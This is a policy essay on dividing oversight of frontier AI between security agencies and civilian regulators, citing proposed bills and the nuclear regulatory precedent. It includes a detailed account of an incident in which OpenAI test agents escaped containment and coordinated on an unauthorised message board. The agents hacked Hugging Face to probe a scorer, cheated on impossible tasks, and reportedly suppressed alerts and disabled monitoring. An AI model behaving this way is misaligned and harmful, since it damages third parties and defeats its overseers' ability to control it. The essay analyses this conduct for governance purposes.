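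A Semafor column gave a different reason for less alarm: there "isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody has a settled method for certifying that an AI model is safe, and private companies hold most of the knowledge. The columnist compared the situation to flying in the 1920s, before decades of regulation and research made it safe, and thought the framework was really meant to give the government an early look at new models. Some of what the government learned about attack and defence would be worth keeping private anyway.

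If the columnist is right, the seven pages probably contain no powerful test that the public lacks. But outsiders can help most while a method is unsettled, especially if they know more than the government does. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published the causes of crashes, so every airline could learn from the others' accidents. The columnist concedes that secret tests for cars or medicines would not inspire confidence.

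Secrecy can also create a security problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive model details and information about cyber threats. A spy who broke in might obtain several companies' secrets at once.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a way to check the tests without publishing them. In Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with technical knowledge is placed to catch a mistake. She makes two recommendations:

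- The Pentagon should appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. Their staff already have secure buildings and experience of classified work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.
- NIST should consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

The first recommendation would give the NSA a second opinion from people who do not depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the government, and the Pentagon sponsors several of the centres she names. Such assessors may find it easier to report that a question is badly designed than that the NSA should not be in charge.

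### How classification could feed on itself

Secrecy might also make the arrangement hard to undo. Leicht argues that once a government classifies important information about AI, control by intelligence agencies begins to reinforce itself. Suppose Congress considers moving the review of models from the NSA to a civilian agency. NSA officials reply that only they have the necessary knowledge, secure facilities and staff. Legislators cannot easily test this claim because the evidence for it is classified. The NSA keeps the work, gains experience that no civilian agency can match, and has a stronger case the next time someone proposes a change.

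Early access to models could have a similar effect. Leicht expects that officials who see every frontier model before its release will realise that they can delay the ones that worry them. They could do this without any new power, by taking longer to run tests or return calls. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with them would wait, and outsiders would see only that the product was late.

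Leicht accepts that the security agencies are responding to a real danger. He calls the case for securitisation "too good on the substance" to attack directly, and expects governments to take more control whatever their critics say. A company can promise only that jailbreaks will be rare or that a thief would need time, and he understands why that does not satisfy an official whose job is to prevent an attack. Because he does not expect to keep the security agencies out, he wants to spread power, chiefly by keeping civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators involved.

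Events since Leicht wrote in August have only partly supported him. The refusal to release any of the 30 records and CAISSI's silence both fit his prediction. But Leicht himself mentions that CAISI recovered from what looked like its end, because officials needed people who were good at testing. Agencies with secrets have also lost such contests before. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, a field in which the NSA had unrivalled expertise, and largely failed. Leicht considers that an exception, because encryption software was easy to spread, whereas frontier AI needs enormous data centres and investment that a government can control.

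### When the inspector wants the product

The objection about conflicting aims is that security bodies want the most capable AI, either to use themselves or to stay ahead of a rival, and that people judge a danger leniently when they want the thing that causes it. This objection would apply even if the bodies published everything. If nobody could overrule them, they might let a project continue that a disinterested inspector would stop.

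American policy supports the first part. On 5 June 2026, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409, Trump issued NSPM-11 to speed up the use of AI in national security. The Congressional Research Service reports that the memorandum tells security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". So the NSA judges how dangerous new models are while its own staff are supposed to be getting access to them.

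In August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). An inspector also needs wide access, so the statement alone does not show a conflict. But Bennet (2026), in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*, described the strategy as a way for the agency to acquire the best AI technology faster.

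Suppose a new model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Officials who protect American hospitals will want to delay its release until the hospitals have repaired their systems, while officials who spy on foreign governments will see that it could help them break into those governments' networks. The NSA employs both kinds of official, and the spies would often be content to keep the model from the public as long as the agency could use it. The NSA may therefore be as strict as any regulator about releases to customers. The conflict between protecting and spying becomes serious when the safe course is for nobody to build or run the model at all.

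The NSA has faced this choice before with ordinary software. It found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years so that it could use the flaw to break into computers. It eventually warned Microsoft, which released a repair in March 2017. In April someone published a hacking tool stolen from the agency that exploited the flaw. Many users still had not installed the repair in May, when attackers whom the American government later linked to North Korea used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The NSA may have gained valuable intelligence by keeping the flaw secret, so its decision was not necessarily foolish, but much of the harm fell on people outside the agency who had no part in that decision.

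Generals who rely on AI have an interest in being able to stop it, but that interest is strongest for faults that would disrupt their own missions. It is weaker for a fault that appears only in much more capable successors, or for a danger that everyone shares while only one country gains the military advantage.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) describe how competition can lower safety standards. Engineers who build nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems must show that the risk stays below an established threshold, the level of harm that a society is willing to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced these methods with vaguer ones, and have used talk of an arms race and of existential risk to justify rapid military adoption of AI. The armed forces could then end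 up with less reliable systems than they would otherwise accept, which would harm national security itself.

They mainly criticise the companies and the safety organisations, not the intelligence agencies, and their argument is mostly about concepts and standards. They do not measure how often competition has led an agency to accept a dangerous system. They are also sceptical of existential risk, so they would not want any agency to organise its work around it. But a reader who takes that risk seriously can still accept their warning, because an official who believes that losing a race would be the worst outcome can use that belief to justify lowering each standard.

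### The quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute that threatened Anthropic's nuclear work began over how the Pentagon could use Claude. The company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not agree, the Pentagon applied the supply chain risk label, which is intended mainly for suppliers that an adversary might exploit.

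The Pentagon reasonably argued that in a democracy, elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use their equipment. A company that sells aircraft, for example, does not choose the targets. The dispute was also about permitted uses rather than extinction, so it is weak evidence of how the department would react to a warning that a model might escape control.

The episode is better evidence about the department's methods. When a supplier would not provide a capability on the department's terms, the department used a power against it that was meant for reducing risk. A developer that remembered this might hesitate to tell the department that a model the department wanted was unsafe. By late April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is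 building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Commerce's testing centre had it too, so the NSA may have wanted it partly for evaluation. Still, it is odd for one part of a department to obtain a company's most capable model within two months of another part declaring the company a risk.

Because the designation was public, Anthropic could challenge it. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action as probable retaliation for the company's views. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Neither ruling settled the dispute, but both courts had an identifiable decision to examine. If the NSA labeled a developer in secret, the developer would have no such decision to bring to court.

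### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States gave a single body the task of both promoting and regulating a dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, in 1946 to take over the army's nuclear weapons work, including building the bombs. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it.

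The two duties soon conflicted. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill about 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s its experts repeated the work for larger reactors and found that the worst accident might kill as many as 45,000. The commission did not publish this result, which could have alarmed the public just as companies were ordering reactors, and released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. The commission could argue that the estimate would mislead people, because it described an extreme accident and gave no reliable probability for one. But withholding the papers kept other scientists from checking the assumptions.

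If a reactor loses its normal cooling water, an emergency system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The commission issued interim rules and continued to license reactors. At public hearings that began in 1972, critics questioned its staff and learned that several of its own safety experts doubted the rules. Meanwhile, the commission had been putting much of its effort into trying to develop a new type of reactor.

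Congress abolished the commission in 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and weapons. The NRC's staff no longer had a duty to help the industry grow. But after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator.

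The split also left out the weapons factories, where the officials who produced nuclear warheads continued to supervise their own safety, mostly in secret. By the late 1980s the public had learned of severe contamination at Hanford in Washington state and at Rocky Flats in Colorado, which the FBI raided in 1989. Congress set up an outside safety board for these sites in 1988, but the board could only make recommendations. The part of the nuclear programme with the strongest claim to secrecy was the last to get an independent inspector, which should worry anyone who wants security bodies to police AI.

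The comparison with AI fails in some respects. The government had invented the reactor and controlled its fuel, so its experts knew at least as much as the companies did, while AI companies know more than any agency. The Atomic Energy Commission could also refuse a licence, which the NSA cannot do for an AI model. And delaying a power station gave the Soviet Union no military advantage, whereas many American officials believe that slowing frontier AI would help China. A regulator with no interest in promoting AI would still face that last problem.

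More importantly, Congress separated promotion from regulation but left the NRC responsible for both routine radiation leaks and the worst meltdowns. The precedent is therefore a good argument for independence but a poor one for giving present harms and existential risk to different bodies.

Independence also has drawbacks. Critics say the NRC's excessive caution held back a clean source of energy, though high construction costs and weak demand for electricity also discouraged new reactors. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

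### Civilian ministries promote AI as well

If promoting a technology disqualifies a body from policing it, many civilian ministries are disqualified too. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business. UK AISI now shares a department with officials who promote the use of AI in public services. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose White House office answered the records request, said in August that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that the White House had excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from its voluntary tests. The White House may have had reasons other than promotion, and The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering extending the tests to open models.

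This reply shows that civilian bodies are not necessarily more independent than security bodies. Moving the work from the NSA to Commerce would replace a body that wants to use AI with one that wants companies to sell it. But a trade ministry usually promotes an industry in public, through speeches, budgets and published plans, so legislators can see the conflict of interest and allow for it, whereas an intelligence agency's plans for a model may be as secret as its tests. Other civilian bodies, such as the FTC and California's Office of Emergency Services, have no duty to promote AI and no operational need for the most capable models.

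## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of the division

An incident in July 2026 offers a check on these arguments about attention, secrecy and speed. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The agents came nowhere near threatening humanity, but they damaged a company and acted against their developer's wishes, so under the proposal both a regulator and a security body could have claimed the case.

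### What the agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran several of its models with reduced safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Some tasks were impossible because the test's designers had made a mistake, and many agents that received one of these looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up.

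METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

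METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had found their answers honestly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. The first people to write about the breach had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. OpenAI treats the breach as a more elaborate version of the fault in the racing game, where an agent went round in circles collecting points, though this time the agents broke into another company's computers.

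The main events took two weeks:

- **8 July:** Agents set up the message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** They attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It suspected an AI agent but did not know whose.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network, where agents were still breaking into internal systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI's staff connected that activity with Hugging Face.
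- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

California's attorney general later sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a less favourable account of the last few days, alleging that OpenAI learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face has said it found out about OpenAI's role in the week of the public announcement, which fits OpenAI's version better. In both accounts, nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening.

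### Why both kinds of body could claim it

Hugging Face suffered a present harm. The intruders reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the lawsuit. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, which the company had to treat as compromised. The safeguards on commercial AI models, which are meant to stop criminals from hacking, also hindered the company's response. They blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack, and the staff used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

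OpenAI also lost control of the agents for days, though not permanently. The agents acted against the company's intentions, and METR found that some recognised the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. During the attack, people could not reliably stop them because nobody at OpenAI knew what they were doing. Once the company noticed, it began shutting down the test. A system that hid better or copied itself elsewhere might have been harder to shut down.

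Experts disagreed about how to describe the breach. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam objected to describing the AI as "going rogue", because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University considered it the most independent hacking by a language model so far. Cools's view suggests a careless company, which a regulator would usually handle, while Shea-Blymyer's suggests a dangerous intruder, which sounds like work for a security agency.

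Both descriptions can be true. OpenAI's choices gave the agents the opportunity to do damage, and the agents' abilities determined how much they could do. To judge whether the company was careless, an investigator has to ask what it knew about those abilities, so it is hard to have separate offices investigate the company's conduct and the agents' abilities.

### Who acted, and with what powers

The outside evaluators had no legal powers. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all, at the company's invitation. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR stated that the report noted any missing information important to its conclusions. The evaluators did not examine OpenAI's response or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's internal network.

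Federal law enforcement was less visible. OpenAI said that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment. A criminal case would be difficult because the main federal law against hacking generally requires someone to have broken into a computer intentionally. Executive Order 14409 told prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer" (Federal Register). That wording fits a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime much better than a company whose agents do something it never wanted.

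The House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked Sam Altman for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach* (2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into both the incident and "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He asked Altman who is liable when AI goes rogue. Committees can demand documents and propose laws, but they cannot order a company to change its tests.

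Fifteen Republican state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI. They demanded that the company keep all relevant records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They argued that the company might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general opened his own investigation and subpoenaed the company, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

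Consumer protection law is an odd basis for stopping a laboratory experiment. It mainly concerns what a business sells and what it tells its customers, and nobody had bought the model that led the attack. The attorneys general presumably used these laws because they had no law written for the purpose. California has one, SB 53, but state officials had said the breach did not meet its reporting threshold.

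California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided this problem by suing on 16 November under two older laws. The first forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and he argues that OpenAI broke it by promising the public careful tests while running dangerous ones. The second covers public nuisances, which are acts that harm a whole community, such as a factory polluting a river. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

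He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. It could be far larger if the court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled. An order to change the tests would probably matter more than either penalty.

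OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

| Who | When in 2026 | Power or legal basis | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | Control of its own systems | Announced the intrusion |
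| OpenAI | 21 July and 26 August | Control of its own systems | Admitted responsibility, isolated the main model, delayed some training and published a report |
| METR and Redwood Research | 29 July to 26 August | OpenAI's invitation | Published a report within an agreed scope |
| FBI and other federal authorities | From July | Laws against computer crime | OpenAI reported contact with them; the FBI declined to comment |
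| White House | Early August | Executive Order 14409 | Completed the voluntary testing framework ordered before the breach |
| House cybersecurity subcommittee | 3 August | Congressional oversight | Asked Altman for a briefing |
| 15 Republican attorneys general | By early August | Consumer protection and privacy laws | Demanded records and a halt to the tests; Alabama issued a subpoena |
| Senate disaster management subcommittee | 9 September | Congressional oversight | Sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October |
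| California attorney general | October and 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Issued a subpoena, then sued |
| EU AI Office | Enforcement powers from 2 August | AI Act | Has no clear power over the unreleased model |
| UK AISI | Throughout | Voluntary cooperation | Can ask for access but cannot insist on it |

The FTC's industry-wide inquiry is not in the table because it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

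European and British authorities had weaker claims than American ones. The EU's AI Office could ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, if OpenAI offered it in Europe, but the main model was never meant for sale. The EU's enforcement powers also did not begin until 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders would not normally see any incident report OpenAI sent. In Britain, a data protection case would depend on whether the breach had exposed personal data that British law covers.

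### What a review before release would have missed

The 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 depend on a planned release, but no release was planned for the model that led the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it an "internal-only research model prototype".

The government's framework was not ready when the breach happened. Officials completed it weeks later, by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The incident therefore tests the order's design, not the skill of the officials who apply it.

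GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of whether government access helps. CAISI had examined the model before its public release on 9 July. The attack on Hugging Face began two days later, and agents running on the model copied some of the company's private data into a public dataset. This does not mean that CAISI did its job badly, because it was testing the model OpenAI planned to sell, with safeguards for customers. The breach happened because OpenAI failed to contain and monitor a version with fewer safeguards.

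The first warnings came even earlier. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent gained forbidden access to the internet on 26 May, during training. An inspector who arrived shortly before a release would have seen the finished model but not this incident. Catching it would have required a right to inspect the company's testing arrangements, or a rule that made the company report such behaviour.

Government testing carries some of the same danger. Testers have to lower a model's safeguards to learn the most it can do, as OpenAI did. If the NSA runs its classified benchmark this way, it will need better containment than OpenAI had, or another group of agents could escape, this time from a government network.

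### What a strict division would have changed

Under a strict version of the proposal, a regulator would have investigated the stolen data and a security body the agents' escape. Both would have needed the same records. The regulator would have needed the history of the escape to show that OpenAI ignored warnings, and the details of the damage would have given the security body a better idea of what the agents could do.

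Something similar went wrong inside OpenAI. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet. In early July, when agents' activity made an internal service fail, the company's security staff closed one weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the agents' unusual behaviour as an ordinary computer fault, and the company resumed its hacking tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

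This is only one company's account, written with hindsight, and better communication might have prevented the mistake without changing who did what. But it is direct evidence of what can happen when the people who study AI behaviour and those who handle security do not share what they know. Under the proposal's third claim, governments would deliberately keep the two groups from sharing knowledge.

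A strict division would also change California's lawsuit. The complaint starts with misleading promises to customers and the public, then quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". If regulators could address only present harms, Bonta would have to leave out those warnings, and perhaps the request for safer testing. Yet his civilian office obtained the admission that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. SGGP reported that OpenAI had made only 27 of those cases public. The figure comes from the company and does not mean 80 cyberattacks, but it shows outsiders that the July incident was not isolated.

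There is also little sign that this work displaced work on present harms. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over chatbots that, they say, hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves. State attorneys general were pursuing both kinds of case within months of each other. Their investigators may still have been short of time, and either set of cases might have moved faster without the other.

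The difference between what METR and California received does favour some separation. METR received more than a thousand complete records of what the agents did and thought. California, which had the legal power to demand evidence, says it got mostly public information, company blog posts and a few dozen censored messages. This fits the argument that companies speak more freely to a body that cannot fine them.

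However, that body need not be part of the security services, since METR is a private non-profit. Its access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgements about what to write. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have needed to worry about being invited again.

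### Whether one security body should have led

The long list of responses can also support the opposite conclusion. Fifteen states, another state acting alone and two committees of Congress asked OpenAI for overlapping information, and none could order it to stop. A company that answers many sets of questions has less time to repair its systems, and it may give each body a different part of the information. One federal body could have collected the evidence once and shared it.

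The first few days after the breach are the best argument for having a security body respond to such attacks. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not who was behind the agent, and it could have been a foreign government. Security agencies specialise in tracing attackers and warning other likely victims. People familiar with the incident told Business Standard that the agents needed only hours for work that would take a talented hacker a couple of weeks. A Senate questionnaire with a three-week deadline is too slow to help against an attack like that.

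Some of the incidents also crossed borders. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. A state attorney general has no authority to deal with Australia on behalf of the United States, but federal diplomats and intelligence officials regularly talk to their Australian counterparts.

No government body, including the security agencies, clearly had the power to halt a dangerous test inside an American company. If the NSA or CISA had been the lead agency, OpenAI would have known whom to call but would not have been required to call. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argued that Congress should replace voluntary practices with standards that the government can enforce. Either a civilian or a security body could enforce such standards.

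A single lead agency can also fail without anyone noticing. If the NSA had been solely in charge and had decided in August that the matter was closed, the states would have had no case to bring, and the public might never have heard of the other incidents. The danger continued after the first reports. According to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A security agency could lead in stopping an attack and identifying its source without gaining the right to keep prosecutors and legislators from asking questions afterwards.

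## Other ways to assign responsibility

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no federal body clearly had the power to stop the test, and no general federal law required the company to report the break-in. Putting a security body in charge of existential risk is one way to close those gaps. Congress could also put a civilian department in charge, have security agencies test models under rules that a regulator enforces, or leave part of the work to organisations outside government.

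### A civilian department in charge

The most detailed American plan for civilian leadership is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It grew out of their June draft of the Great American AI Act. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive companies' reports and license independent assessors. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could take developers to court, and most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

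A developer's duties would depend on its size, and each group would also have the duties of the group above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; send Commerce a summary every three months of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally |
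| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor to monitor it continuously |

The bill uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, counting the deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a particular way. It might give help with a weapon that public sources don't offer, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition leaves out gradual disempowerment. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the Under Secretary would have little say over the Pentagon's use of AI.

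A very large developer's safeguards would be adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweighed the catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each was. In principle, this gives extinction great weight. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths:

8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 8,000

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of an unprecedented event, and a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could claim enormous benefits in reply.

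Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once they had good reason to believe one had occurred. These include the theft of model weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The June draft left out deception. If someone might soon die or be seriously hurt, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

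Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the Hugging Face breach was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach as a loss of control, although it doesn't define that term. But the report would have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department and any state attorneys general who had signed up for such reports. Congress would have learned of it through a yearly summary that names no companies.

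### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer used it only internally. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
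2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it if the danger continues.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. This procedure would have given Anthropic much more protection than it had in the Fable 5 case.

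The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), confirms that the order would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An NSA director who thought a model was about to cause a disaster would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce to issue the order. The rule protects companies from improvised use of other powers, but if the Secretary were mistaken, or reluctant to hurt an important American company, no other federal official could restrict the model because of that risk. Commerce would also both promote and regulate the AI industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did with nuclear power.

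A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to a security body. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, and companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, their shutdown powers could conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would override any law that did not expressly refer to its own procedure.

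The FRONTIER Act provides the civilian lead but not the security advisers. It names no security agency and doesn't mention CAISI, although the June draft would have sent incident reports there. The Under Secretary could ask CAISI's staff for help, since they work in the same department, and could form expert panels to advise on licensing assessors. But the bill wouldn't require the NSA to warn Commerce that a foreign government was trying to steal a model, or the NNSA to help test one for nuclear secrets. Congress could add those duties without changing who decides. The EU's AI Office, also a civilian lead, has similar difficulty getting intelligence from member states.

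### Preemption and the end of the 119th Congress

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 deal largely with these subjects. States could still protect children, enforce general laws, and regulate how businesses use AI. The ban covers fewer subjects than the three-year one in the June draft, but it has no end date.

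Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive. The technology industry wants a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

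The bill is unlikely to pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill expires. The House referred it to two committees in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its sponsors can reintroduce it in January, but Trahan had not published the full text of her new version by the end of November.

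The new Democratic majorities make some AI law more likely, but it is unclear which. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the main ideas and no agreement on preemption. Responsibility is also in dispute within Congress, where Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), describe incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special House panel on AI that would take work away from them.

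Crowell & Moring name Senator Mark Warner as a possible chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, and his plan would have NIST lead the testing of AI models. His position suggests that support for civilian testing extends beyond people who distrust the intelligence agencies.

Leicht wanted Congress to pass legislation before the elections, even if the rush made it somewhat worse. He expected the executive to gain more power while Congress waited, and observed that laws passed late, in reaction to events, often strengthen the executive further. His example was the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks.

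### Public rules and secret tests

Governments could also divide the work by task instead of by type of danger. Security bodies would run the tests that depend on classified knowledge, such as tests of whether a model reveals how to make a nuclear weapon. A regulator would write the public rules, decide what to do about each model and enforce the decision. Officials would only need to decide whether testing for a danger required classified knowledge, not whether the danger was present or existential.

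Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, has suggested many of the rules such a system would need. Writing in Tech Policy Press about the White House's unpublished framework, she accepted that the government could reasonably review powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret. She wanted the rest of the process to be public and predictable:

- Developers could work out, before training finished, whether a model would need review.
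- Each review would have a time limit. When it expired, the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.
- The reviewers would choose from a fixed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law.
- The developer would receive written reasons and could appeal to a different authority.
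- The public would get yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction.

She also wanted published criteria for deciding which organisations get early access to a model. About 100 had it in August, and outsiders could not tell how officials had chosen them.

De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. American rules have long included public limits on, for example, encryption key length and computer performance, so a manufacturer could know its obligations without learning how intelligence agencies would attack its product.

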